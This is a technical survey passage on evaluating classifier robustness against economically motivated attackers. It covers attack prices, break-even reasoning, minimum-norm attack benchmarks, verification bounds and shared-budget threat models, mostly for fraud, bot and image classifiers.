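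The relevant price also depends on what the attacker can use instead. A Facebook account registered in Russia, where a verification cost $0.08 on average, can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number, so an influence campaign there needs local numbers. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but showed no such link to elections on Facebook or Instagram. An evaluator should therefore look for the cheapest account from any country when testing a Facebook detector, but the cheapest local account when testing a WhatsApp detector. Either price can go out of date; by September 2025, for example, vendors had suspended Russian verifications because of a new Russian law.

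Features that look alike in a table can cost an attacker very different amounts to fake. An earlier study by one of the Cambridge researchers found that about ten euros bought either 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments, so a fake comment cost 450 times as much as a fake view.

### Allowing for uncertain prices

Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound is enough when a price is uncertain, because a model that withstands an attacker who pays the lower price also withstands one who pays more. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who is unsure of the attacker's gain should estimate it on the high side.

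Very cautious estimates can make the result useless, though. In the ten-input example with a gain of 4.5, halving every cost raises the number of inputs worth attacking from five to eight and lowers predicted accuracy from 40% to 10%. If the evaluator uses the lowest conceivable cost for everything, the attacker will hardly ever decline, and the test will be almost the same as the standard one.

It therefore helps to find out which cost estimates matter before refining any of them. Allagan and colleagues did this for one of their phishing detectors. Doubling the costs of the quick changes doubled the median minimum cost of evasion, from two units to four. Halving or doubling the costs of the slowest changes left the median at two, because the lowest-cost evasions hardly used them. The median also stayed at two in 50 trials that randomly changed every cost by up to 20%. Across their models,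 roughly 80% or more of the changes in the lowest-cost evasions involved just three of the 30 features, one of which was the site's security certificate. An evaluator of these detectors would do better with careful cost estimates for those three features than with rough estimates for all 30.

### What the attacks earned

Kireev and colleagues use their prices to define two attackers. The cost-bounded attacker has the same budget $\varepsilon$ for every input, as in the standard test, but the budget is in dollars:

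$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{F}(x,y)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \ne y\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,x') \le \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{F}(x,y)$ is the set of altered inputs that are possible in practice. The utility-bounded attacker follows the break-even rule with a required profit margin, $\tau$, so the budget for each input is $g(x) - \tau$.

A thief with a margin of $50 will spend up to $150 to disguise a $200 payment and won't try to disguise a $40 one. The margin has the same effect as adding $50 to the cost of each attacked input.

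Kireev and colleagues set the attacker's gain to the amount of the payment or loan. For Twitter accounts, they use the number of followers, which in effect values each follower at a dollar.

The attack algorithm searches a graph of all the possible versions of an input. A link joins any two versions that differ in one feature and is labeled with the price of that change. The algorithm starts at the original input, checks the model's score for every version one change away, and moves to the one that shifts the score furthest per dollar. It repeats this until the model's decision flips or the attacker can't afford any further change. The attacker needs to see the model's scores but not its inner workings.

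This greedy search can miss the cheapest attack because it never reverses a choice. Kireev and colleagues compared it with a slower search that always finds the cheapest attack. The median greedy attack cost the minimum, but the average cost was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few attacks cost over 100 times the minimum.

On the Twitter data, an attacker who could spend $1,000 on any account flipped the decision on 80.2% of the accounts that the models had classified correctly, averaged over three types of model. An attacker who declined any attack that cost more than the account was worth flipped only 21.6%.

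On the card-fraud data, the success rate was nearly the same with a cost limit of $30 per payment (56.6%) as with a limit equal to the payment itself (56.2%). All three changes together cost only $20.30, which is presumably less than most payments are worth, so the thief has little reason to decline to attack.

The average profit from a successful cost-bounded attack on the fraud detectors ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. It was highest for TabNet, a neural network designed for tables of data, where the attack could disguise nearly every payment. The success rate against logistic regression, a much simpler model, was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model classified only 62% of transactions correctly even without an attack. On the home-loan data, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000.

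These profits depend heavily on the assumed gain. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card to buy goods for $200 but can resell them for only $20. If the disguise costs $20.30, the thief loses money. The loan figures count the whole loan as profit, which assumes the borrower never repays any of it.

### Training against the wrong attacker

The simplest defence against all these attacks is to ignore every feature that the attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues measured how much this would reduce accuracy.

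| | Twitter bots | Card fraud | Home loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 77.5% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| Model without the changeable features | 77.3% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Random guessing | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

The loss was so small for Twitter bots that the researchers looked for no other defence, but for home loans it left the model only a little better than chance.

On the other two data sets, they tried adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs that an attack has already altered. The graph search was too slow to run on thousands of training inputs, so they replaced it with a faster method. This method allows impossible in-between values, such as half of one card type and half of another, at prices no higher than the real ones. The attacker in training therefore has at least as many options as the real attacker.

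The defense worked when the defender had guessed the attacker's objective and limits correctly. Cost-bounded attackers made a profit only by spending more than the defender had assumed. For example, an attacker with $1,000 to spend made a high profit from a model trained to resist attackers with $10. On the fraud data, utility-bounded attackers succeeded only if they would accept a smaller profit than the defender had assumed.

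Wrongly assuming a cost-bounded attacker did more harm than wrongly assuming a profit-seeking one. Training against the profit-seeking attacker also made models more robust to the cost-bounded one on both data sets. Training against the cost-bounded attacker helped against the profit-seeking one on the fraud data, but with a budget of $30 it reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the changeable features would have been better. On the home-loan data it hardly helped, and with a budget of $4,000 it increased the attacker's profit. That budget is small next to loans worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it gives the largest loans no more protection than the smallest.

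Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend training against the profit-seeking attacker when the objective is unknown, though this still requires an estimate of the gain. They also tested a thief who could raise the amount of a payment, a change the training had not allowed for. Training still helped, but stronger training no longer reliably gave a more robust model.

### When only some errors are useful

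The gain can also depend on which error the attacker causes. A classifier with ten or a thousand classes can make many different errors, and most of them may be worthless to a particular attacker. In the example, two inputs cost 2 to flip. Suppose that, for each of them, the error that costs 2 is useless to the attacker and a useful error costs at least 5. An attacker who gains 4.5 from a useful error then leaves both inputs alone, and accuracy rises from 40% to 60%.

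In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) record how harmful each error is in a table with a row for each true class and a column for each wrong answer. They call the entries costs, but the entries represent harm to whoever runs the model, not the attacker's expenses. They train the model to resist the harmful errors in particular, using a method that can prove that no perturbation within the budget causes a given error.

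In a test on handwritten digits, neglecting harmless errors made more images provably safe. When the only harmful error was mistaking another digit for a 1, the number of images that could not be proved safe fell from 198 to 12, out of 8,865. Accuracy on unaltered images didn't suffer. The gain is smaller when more kinds of error are harmful. When every error on an odd digit was harmful, the share of images that could not be proved safe fell only from 14.5% to 10.0%.

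Zhang and Evans consider a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. They set the harm of misreading a digit as a higher one to the square of the difference between the two, so misreading a 1 as a 9 is 64 times as harmful as misreading it as a 2. Their training cut the average harm from 2.25 to 0.95. The square only roughly approximates the forger's gain, which on a real cheque would also depend on the digit's position.

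Plain accuracy can rank attacks in the wrong order when errors differ in harm. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into 100 sensitive ones and 900 others. They assigned 200 units of harm to mistaking a sensitive class for one of the others, and between 1 and 5 units to every other error. An attack that aimed at random wrong answers lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 57.0% and raised average harm from 6.5 to 8.4. An attack that aimed to do harm lowered accuracy only to 60.1% but raised average harm to 13.9. Hartnett and colleagues say they chose most of the harm values arbitrarily. They don't know, for example, whether missing a malignant tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse than a false alarm.

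Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, fill in the table from the attacker's side, entering 1 for each error the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. Their attackers can make any change up to 8/255 without penalty, as in the standard test. They tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model against several of these attackers.

| What the attacker wants | Accuracy |
|---|---|
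| Any error | 45.5% |
| Any of three wrong labels for each class | 58.5% on average |
| One particular wrong label for each class | 69.9% on average |
| Nothing (no attack) | 79.8% |

Accuracy depends on which errors are useful to the attacker, as well as how many. Against attackers with one useful label per class, accuracy ranged from 59.8% to 77.3%. It was lower when the attacker wanted to pass off one animal as another, or one vehicle as another, than when the goal was to pass off animals as vehicles.

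Because these attacks are free, only the order of the attacker's preferences matters. An attacker who values one error at 10 and another at 1 tries for the first and settles for the second if that fails. If changes cost money, the amounts matter too, since the attacker wouldn't pay 2 to cause an error worth 1.

Ehrenberg and colleagues also propose a way to train models against such attackers. For each training image, the method searches for the perturbation that makes the model most confident in one of the labels the attacker wants, then trains the model on the altered image. A developer who is unsure what the attacker wants can train against the worst attacker in a set of plausible ones. If the set includes every possible attacker, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

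The next table compares this method with ordinary adversarial training when the developer expects an attacker who wants only confusions between animals and vehicles.

| Training | No attack | Attacker wants animal–vehicle confusions | Attacker wants any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against any error | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Against animal–vehicle confusions | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing the attacker correctly gains 6.0 points of accuracy under attack, and guessing wrong loses 12.1. If these were the only two possible attackers, the guess would have to be right about two-thirds of the time for the gains to outweigh the losses. The specialised model is also 5.3 points more accurate when nobody attacks, so a less reliable guess would be enough if attacks are rare.

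The loss can be larger if the attacker knows what the developer assumed. Using a different type of network, Ehrenberg and colleagues tested an attacker who sought only the errors that the specialised training had neglected. The specialised model's accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 46.4% for the model trained against any error. Mixing other attackers into the training reduced the loss from a wrong assumption, but ordinary adversarial training still did better against the worst attackers outside the developer's assumptions.

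A developer may be able to infer from past attacks what an attacker wants. In a simulation, Ehrenberg and colleagues recovered every useful label from attacks on an undefended model using the wrong answers alone. Many attacks on a robust model fail, and for attackers with one useful label per class, the wrong answers were enough to identify the attacker's target only 54% of the time. Using the exact perturbations as well raised this to 100%, but finding a perturbation requires both the original image and the altered one, and a developer who catches a real attack may have only the altered one.

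### People who are not attackers

Economists and computer scientists have studied similar choices under the name "strategic classification". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a game in which a Jury publishes a classifier and a Contestant can then change their own features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection is worth −1, so changing a rejection to an acceptance gains them 2. The Contestant then follows the break-even rule, and the gain is the same for everyone.

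One example is a school that admits children according to the number of books at home, which predicts success at school. Parents can buy books they will never read. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 40 to get a child in. If the school sets the bar at 100, every family with 60 or more gets in. If it sets the bar at 140, only families that already had at least 100 will reach it. The school then admits exactly the children it wants, but families with between 100 and 139 books have to buy more to get in.

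Unlike fraud, this kind of gaming breaks no rules, and both sides can benefit from the same decision, as when a good student gets into a good school. A change can also correct an error by winning acceptance for a qualified applicant whom the model would otherwise have rejected. Hardt and colleagues judge the classifier by whether it gives the right answer for the person's original features. An evaluator who counted every changed input as an attack would therefore overstate the damage.

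Strategic classification usually makes stronger assumptions about costs than Kireev and colleagues do. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) says the field typically assumes that everyone wants the positive decision and faces the same costs, which the classifier's designer knows. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops the assumption of known and identical costs. Its classifier improves over many rounds by learning from how people respond. This suits a lender with a steady stream of applicants better than a bank that discovers a fraud only after losing the money.

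Rough cost estimates may be good enough for some purposes. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using costs that only roughly reflected what spammers lose by changing a message. For example, removing a link to malware had a high cost because it defeats the purpose of the message. Even with substantial errors in the costs, their classifier did better than a standard one when there was even a little gaming.

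### Guessing at motives

All these methods require the evaluator to guess what the attacker wants, and attackers can change their minds. A vandal who sticks patches on road signs may want to cause a crash one day and just be amused the next. Ehrenberg and colleagues reply that the standard test also requires a guess, because a developer has to assume that attackers will stay within $\varepsilon$.

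They concede that, for a given $\varepsilon$, ordinary adversarial training is safer because it defends against attackers with any motive. Their approach requires the same guess about $\varepsilon$ and another about what the attacker wants. The second guess matters most in training, where a mistake leaves the model more vulnerable to the errors that the developer dismissed. An evaluator can test a model against several motives without changing it.

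Some motives are safer to assume than others. A thief wants a fraudulent payment to pass as legitimate, and it's hard to imagine one who wants a legitimate payment flagged as fraud. The evaluator of a fraud detector still has to guess how much the thief gains and pays, but can check those guesses against the size of past frauds and the going rate for a stolen card, and revise them when prices change. An evaluator can't check the cost of changing a pixel by 8/255 this way, because that change has no market price.

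## Measuring what it costs to flip each input

A price list gives the cost of any particular change, but the break-even rule requires the cost of the cheapest change that works, which the evaluator has to find by attacking the model. Most available attacks were built for images and measure a perturbation with a norm, which can substitute for money when the attacker's expenses are proportional to it. If every altered feature costs the same, the total cost is the $\ell_0$ count times that price. If the cost grows in proportion to the size of each change, the evaluator can rescale the features so that one unit costs the same in each, and use $\ell_1$. Where no norm fits, as with the prices for card fraud, the evaluator can look for the cheapest change with the graph search of Kireev and colleagues.

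### From single inputs to a curve

The evaluator first runs the model on the unaltered inputs and records a cost of zero for each one it gets wrong. On each remaining input, the evaluator runs several attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, and keeps the smallest size that any of them finds. If they all fail, the recorded cost is infinite. Sorting the costs gives the accuracy–budget curve. At a budget $\varepsilon$, robust accuracy is the share of the $n$ inputs whose recorded cost $d(x_i)$ exceeds the budget:

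$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{d(x_i) > \varepsilon\}$$

For the ten invented inputs, the curve falls as follows.

| Budget per input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

One round of attacks therefore gives the accuracy at every budget. The evaluator should keep each input's cost as well as the curve. When gains differ between inputs, the evaluator has to compare each cost with the gain from the same input, and the curve doesn't show which input has which cost. If the estimated gains change, the evaluator can use the saved costs to redo the comparison without attacking the model again.

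An infinite cost may mean that the attack is faulty, not that the input is impossible to flip. Some changes to a web page or a payment record are impossible, but an image attack with no size limit could replace the picture with one from another class, so it should always succeed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attack software, uses this as a test for faulty attacks. One library's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack fooled CIFAR-10 models on only 43% of images, even with no limit on the $\ell_\infty$ size of the change. An evaluator who relied on it would have recorded more than half of the images as impossible to flip.

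### Two kinds of attack

Fixed-budget attacks look for the perturbation that raises the loss most without exceeding $\varepsilon$. The best known, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats small steps like those of the fast gradient sign method and projects the perturbation back to within the budget whenever it exceeds $\varepsilon$. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so they search directly for the minimum cost, as measured by a norm.

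A fixed-budget attack isn't designed to stop as soon as it succeeds, so the size of its perturbation is a poor estimate of the smallest one that would work. A minimum-norm attack aims for a point just past the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. This is a harder optimization problem because an answer is either right or wrong, which provides no useful gradient for gradient descent.

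Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, get round this with the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin changes smoothly and is negative only when the model is wrong. Their attack, FMN, extends an earlier one that worked only for $\ell_2$. It adjusts a budget and a perturbation in turn:

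1. Start with no perturbation and a budget of zero.
2. Compute the margin $m$ and its gradient at the current point.
3. If the model is still right and no error has turned up so far, estimate the distance to the boundary by assuming that the margin will keep falling at its present rate. The new budget is $\|\delta\| + m/\|\nabla m\|_q$, where $\|\nabla m\|_q$ is the fastest rate at which the margin can fall per unit of perturbation.
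4. If the model is right but an earlier step did find an error, raise the budget by a small fraction $\gamma$.
5. If the model is wrong, save the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, and cut the budget by the fraction $\gamma$.
6. Move the perturbation one step in the direction that lowers the margin, shrink it to fit the budget, and clip any values outside the valid range.
7. Return to step 2 with a smaller $\gamma$ and a smaller step. At the end, report the smallest perturbation saved.

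For the input that needs a perturbation of size 4 to flip, the margin starts at 6 and falls by 2 per unit, so the first budget is 6/2 = 3. If the perturbation fills the budget each time, the model is still right at 3, with a margin of 1.2 that now falls by 1 per unit, so the next budget is 3 + 1.2 = 4.2. The model is wrong at 4.2, and the attack saves that size. With $\gamma$ at about 5%, the budget then drops to 3.99, where the model is right again, and rises to about 4.19. As $\gamma$ shrinks, the budget swings less and the saved size approaches 4.

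Pintor and colleagues ran FMN and four rival attacks on seven classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. FMN often got within 10% of its final answer in 10 to 30 queries to the model. The measured size of the change needed to fool a classifier also depended on the attack's settings. Against one robust digit classifier, the Brendel–Bethge attack needed to change a median of 8 pixels when they tuned it separately for each image, and 152 when they used one setting for all images. For FMN, the two medians were 9 and 33. An evaluator who ran only the Brendel–Bethge attack, without tuning it for each image, could have overestimated the number of pixels needed by a factor of 19.

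### Finding the minimum with a fixed-budget attack

An evaluator who has only a fixed-budget attack can run it at different budgets to find the smallest one that flips an input. AttackBench doubles the budget after each failure and halves it after each success until it has one budget that fails and one that works. It then repeatedly halves the gap between them by testing the midpoint. For the input that takes a budget of 5 to flip, a search starting at 1 fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. Six more runs narrow the gap from 4 units to a sixteenth of a unit.

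Cinà and colleagues allow ten runs and a total of 2,000 queries per input, where computing the model's answer and computing a gradient each count as a query. Each run gets about 200 queries, so it may fail because it was too short. Even so, this search made APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, one of the best minimum-norm attacks in the comparison. The search works badly when runs waste queries. For example, one software library restarts APGD from five random points instead of one, which uses up the queries before the search reaches small budgets.

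### Errors in one direction

An attack may miss a perturbation that needs less budget, so the budget recorded for an input can be too high but never too low. The whole accuracy–budget curve is therefore an upper bound on the true curve, like any measured robust accuracy.

Suppose the gain is 4.5 and an attack overstates every cost in the ten-input example by 20%. The input that costs 4 is recorded at 4.8, so the evaluator counts it as not worth attacking and reports an accuracy of 50%. A real attacker would flip it for a profit of 0.5, bringing accuracy down to 40%. The input that costs 3 is recorded at 3.6 and still counts as attacked. An overstatement changes whether an input counts as attacked only when it pushes the recorded cost above the gain, which takes more than 12.5% for the first input and more than 50% for the second.

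A fixed cost of entering can magnify the mistake. The overstated costs make the attacker's total profit appear to be 8.4 instead of 10.5. If entering costs 9, the evaluator will predict that the attacker stays away and accuracy remains at 90%, when in fact the attacker enters and accuracy is 40%.

This also tells the evaluator where to spend more computation. Once an input's recorded cost is below the gain, a better attack can't change its verdict. Further searching is useful only on inputs that currently look too expensive, starting with those just above break-even. (With a fixed cost, the profits on the cheap inputs matter too, so they also need accurate figures.)

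An error of 20% is realistic, at least for older attacks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with true minimums on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They used a verifier, a program that either proves that no perturbation up to a given size causes an error or returns one that does. Starting from the attack's result, they ran a binary search until the interval containing the minimum was narrower than 0.001. They tried nine wrong labels for each of ten images, and the verifier finished 38 of these 90 searches on the ordinary network under $\ell_\infty$. In those 38, the smallest perturbation was on average about 12% smaller than the one the attack had found. In many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller, so the attack had overstated the minimum by 43% to 67%.

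The errors also clustered by image. When the attack did badly on an image for one wrong label, it often did badly for the others. The slope at the original image led away from the nearest successful perturbation, and gradient descent ended at a worse one. Restarting from random nearby points didn't help much. An evaluator therefore can't correct the recorded costs by reducing them all by 12%.

Real attackers search imperfectly too, so an evaluator can reasonably treat the cost that a good attack finds as the one that matters, but only if the attacker's software is no better than the evaluator's. Attackers can wait for better attacks to appear, whereas the evaluator has to report a number now.

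### Scoring the attacks themselves

Since nobody knows the true minimums for large networks, Cinà and colleagues compare attacks with one another. They tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. For each image, they took the smallest successful perturbation that any attack had found. The resulting curve is the lowest that the whole pool could produce, and an attack scores well if its own curve lies close to it:

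$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{pool}}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the pool's curve reaches zero, $A_{\text{attack}}$ and $A_{\text{pool}}$ are the areas under the attack's and the pool's curves up to that budget, and $\rho(0)$ is clean accuracy. The score is 1 for an attack that matches the pool on every image and 0 for an attack that finds no adversarial example within $\varepsilon_0$.

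In the ten-input example, the pool's area is 4.1, which is the average minimum cost. An attack that overstates every cost by 20% has an area of 4.72 rather than 4.92, because the measure ignores anything past 10. Its optimality is (9 − 4.72)/(9 − 4.1), or 87%. The same attack got the accuracy wrong by ten points at a gain of 4.5. Its optimality can still be high because the score averages over all budgets, while a break-even calculation depends on only one.

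The best attacks on CIFAR-10 scored 98.4% for $\ell_0$, 93.2% for $\ell_1$, 92.9% for $\ell_2$ and 97.6% for $\ell_\infty$. Several common attacks scored below 40%. Nearly all the leading attacks used only the gradient's direction, not its length, and none of the best attacks used a fixed step size.

Scores could differ more between two implementations of the same attack than between two different attacks. Under $\ell_1$, APGD scored 90.9% with its inventors' code and 26% with the library that restarts it five times. On ImageNet under $\ell_2$, the inventors' code scored 36.2% and another library's version 95.9%, apparently because the two used different loss functions by default. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises users to check attack code before relying on it. A simple check is to run two implementations on the same inputs and look for large differences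 in the perturbation sizes they record.

### Combining attacks

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, worked out which attacks to combine when the evaluator can make only a limited number of queries. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and a new version of APGD that adjusts its budget as it runs. Most can restart from random points, and all can target particular wrong classes. No single attack matched the combined pool on every model, so the procedure keeps the best of several results for each input.

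Scionis and colleagues' method starts with no attacks and adds queries in blocks. At each step it gives queries to whichever attack would raise average optimality most per extra query. They recorded the combinations at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ combination uses 800 queries for FMN and 3,200 for two variants of the new APGD. They chose the combinations using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model.

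AutoAttack, the standard choice, tests one budget at a time, so they ran it at ten budgets and joined the points into a curve. The table shows how often the largest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on the 13 test models.

| | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality over the whole curve | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Robust accuracy at the usual budget | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

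For $\ell_\infty$ at the usual budget, AutoAttack was still stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average. The biggest improvements came under $\ell_2$. One ImageNet model had a robust accuracy of 20.3% against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the largest combination, so almost a quarter of its apparent robustness was due to AutoAttack's weakness.

Average optimality on the test models was between 98.9% and 99.6% for these three norms. In the ten-input example, overstating every cost by 1% gives a score of 99.4%, so errors of this size would matter only for inputs very close to break-even. But the scores only compare an attack with the best attacks in the pool, which all use gradients. Scionis and colleagues say their method doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that hide or break the gradient. Against such a defence, every attack in the pool could fail on the same inputs and still score close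 to 100%.

Extra queries can only lower the recorded costs, so if the combination with the fewest queries shows that a model is too weak, the evaluator can stop there. If the model does well at 4,000 queries, the evaluator has reason to run the other combinations.

### Proving that an input is safe

Running more attacks can't prove that an input is hard to flip. That takes a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that flips it, which a verifier can supply by proving that no perturbation below a certain size works. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes this minimum size as lying between an upper bound from attacks and a lower bound from verifiers.

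An input is worth attacking if the cost found by the attack is below the gain, and safe from this attacker if the proven lower bound is at least the gain. Otherwise its status is unknown. Suppose the attack overstates each cost in the example by 20% and the verifier can prove a lower bound of only half the true cost. At a gain of 4.5, four inputs are certainly worth attacking and the model already gets one wrong. Only the input that costs 10 is provably safe, with a lower bound of 5. The other four are undecided, so accuracy is between 10% and 50%. If the verifier could prove 80% of each cost, the inputs that cost 6 and 8 would also be provably safe, and accuracy would be between 30% and 50%.

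Proofs also show whether a defence has increased the smallest change that flips an input or only made that change harder for current software to find. Carlini, Katz and colleagues found that adversarial training multiplied this minimum by 4.2 on the cases their verifier could solve. No future attack can overturn that result, but it holds only for those images and that very small network.

The smallest perturbation that flips an input is hard to compute. The survey *SoK* (2020) distinguishes complete verifiers, which report failure only when a successful perturbation exists, from incomplete ones, which may also report failure on safe inputs. Complete verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The survey adds that, unless P = NP, no fast verifier is guaranteed to prove any fixed fraction of the true minimum, so an evaluator can't count on the 50% or 80% in the example.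 *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the same choice between approximate bounds and much slower exact ones.

If a network is small enough, verification can replace attacks. Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, use verifiers to study how the largest safe perturbation, which they call the critical $\varepsilon$, varies from input to input. They report that adversarial training usually raised these values significantly, on both training data and new data. For large networks, an evaluator might use the verifier only on the inputs that matter most, such as the most valuable payments, and use attacks for the rest.

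### When the search itself costs money

The attacker has to search for a cheap perturbation too, and pays for the computation. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, add this to the size of the perturbation:

$$B = \|\delta\|_p + \theta\, T$$

$T$ is the time the attack took, and $\theta$ is the weight the attacker gives to time. The standard test sets $\theta = 0$. Sheatsley and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 without estimating the value for any real attacker. In a cost calculation, $\theta$ would be the price of a unit of computing time divided by the price of a unit of perturbation.

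They took apart eight known attacks and recombined the pieces: four loss functions, three ways of picking out important features, three norms, four optimizers, and two optional steps. This gave 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran them all on seven data sets covering phishing, network intrusion, malware and images, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. For comparison, they defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which at each budget uses whichever attack lowers accuracy most.

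None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget, and the rankings depended heavily on the setting. On handwritten digits under $\ell_2$, the ten best attacks against the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th against the adversarially trained one. Rankings on CIFAR-10 didn't resemble those on any other data set. Counting time toward the budget changed the order considerably under $\ell_0$, gradually under $\ell_2$ and hardly at all under $\ell_\infty$.

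Later work has improved on parts of this. The Pareto ensemble picks one attack for the whole data set at each budget, so it can miss what the attacks achieve together. Suppose one attack needs a budget of 1 to flip input A and 5 to flip input B, and another does the reverse. At a budget of 1, either attack alone leaves accuracy at 50%, while taking the better result for each input brings it to 0%. AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* both take the best result for each input. Sheatsley and colleagues found that the Adam optimizer won more comparisons than any other, but the leading attacks in AttackBench use it only occasionally. Many of the 568 new attacks beat the eight known ones, but those eight didn't include FMN or most of the other attacks that now lead the rankings. Neither later benchmark tested the new attacks, so it isn't known whether any of them would still be competitive.

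The claim that an attack's performance depends on the setting has held up better, as APGD's very different results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet suggest. The later benchmarks also cap computation but don't penalize attacks for using more of it within the cap. Their scores therefore don't reflect the tradeoff between score and running time that an attacker trying to save computation would face. On ImageNet under $\ell_1$, for example, APGD scored 98% in AttackBench, while PDPGD scored 97.3% in about a third of the time.

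The attacker pays for each search before knowing what it will find, which the formula ignores when it adds time to each perturbation's cost. Suppose each search costs 0.3 in the ten-input example and the attacker can't tell in advance which inputs are cheap to flip. Searching all nine correctly classified inputs costs 2.7 and cuts the total profit from 10.5 to 7.8. The attacker has already spent that money when choosing which inputs to flip, so it still flips the same five and accuracy is still 40%. If each search cost 1.2, searching all nine would cost 10.8, more than the 10.5 the attacks could earn, and the attacker wouldn't start. Computation therefore acts mostly as a fixed cost, unless the attacker can guess which inputs are cheap and search only those.

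## Letting the attacker share a budget across inputs or moments

In the standard test, the attacker can't move unused budget from one input to another. If the limit is 4 per input and flipping an input takes only 1, the attacker can't use the other 3 on a harder input. Many real attackers can move their resources around. A fraudster with $1,000 for disguises can spend nothing on most payments and a lot on a few, and someone jamming a radio link can save the battery for the moment when jamming does the most damage. These attackers have a shared budget, a limit on the total or average that they can divide among inputs or moments as they like.

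### From an average limit to a limit per input

Suppose the attacker perturbs input $i$ by an amount $d_i$, which is zero for an input left alone. A shared budget over $n$ inputs requires

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$$

The index $p$ determines how freely the attacker can shift the budget between inputs. At $p = 1$ the limit applies to the average perturbation size. At $p = 2$ it applies to the root-mean-square, so a perturbation twice as large uses four times as much of the budget. As $p$ grows, the largest perturbation counts for more. At $p = \infty$ no perturbation may exceed $\varepsilon$, which is the usual per-input limit.

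The Wasserstein threat model lets the attacker share a budget across inputs. The attacker may replace the test set with any other set within a Wasserstein distance of $\varepsilon$, as long as every input keeps its true label. This distance is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one set into the other. Papers also call such attacks distributional, because the limit applies to the whole distribution of inputs.

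The ten invented inputs, which require budgets of 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 to flip, give these results for $\varepsilon = 4$.

| $p$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Robust accuracy | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

An average of 4 over the ten inputs allows a total of 40. Flipping every correctly classified input except the last brings the total to 31, and flipping the last as well would bring it to 41. If the limit of 4 applies to the root-mean-square instead, the squares may add up to 160. The squares for the same eight flips add up to 159, so there are again nine errors, including the model's original mistake.

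Perturbations that satisfy the limit at one value of $p$ also satisfy it at every smaller value. A sharing attacker is therefore at least as strong as the standard attacker with the same $\varepsilon$, and the standard robust accuracy is no longer a lower bound on accuracy against a sharing attacker.

### Where the extra errors come from

Nine errors against six may overstate the power of sharing, because the attacker with a limit of 4 per input needed only 12 of its possible 40 units to flip its five inputs. Of the other 28 units, 4 were for the input that the model already got wrong, 8 were left over from the five successes, and 16 were for the four inputs that needed more than 4 each.

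If the sharing attacker has only those 12 units, it also causes six errors, on the same inputs. The standard attacker already flips the five inputs that need the fewest units, and a sixth flip would exceed the budget. The same argument works however many units each input needs, because an attacker with a limit per input always flips the inputs that need the fewest. The whole gap between the two attackers therefore comes from allowance that the standard attacker leaves unused.

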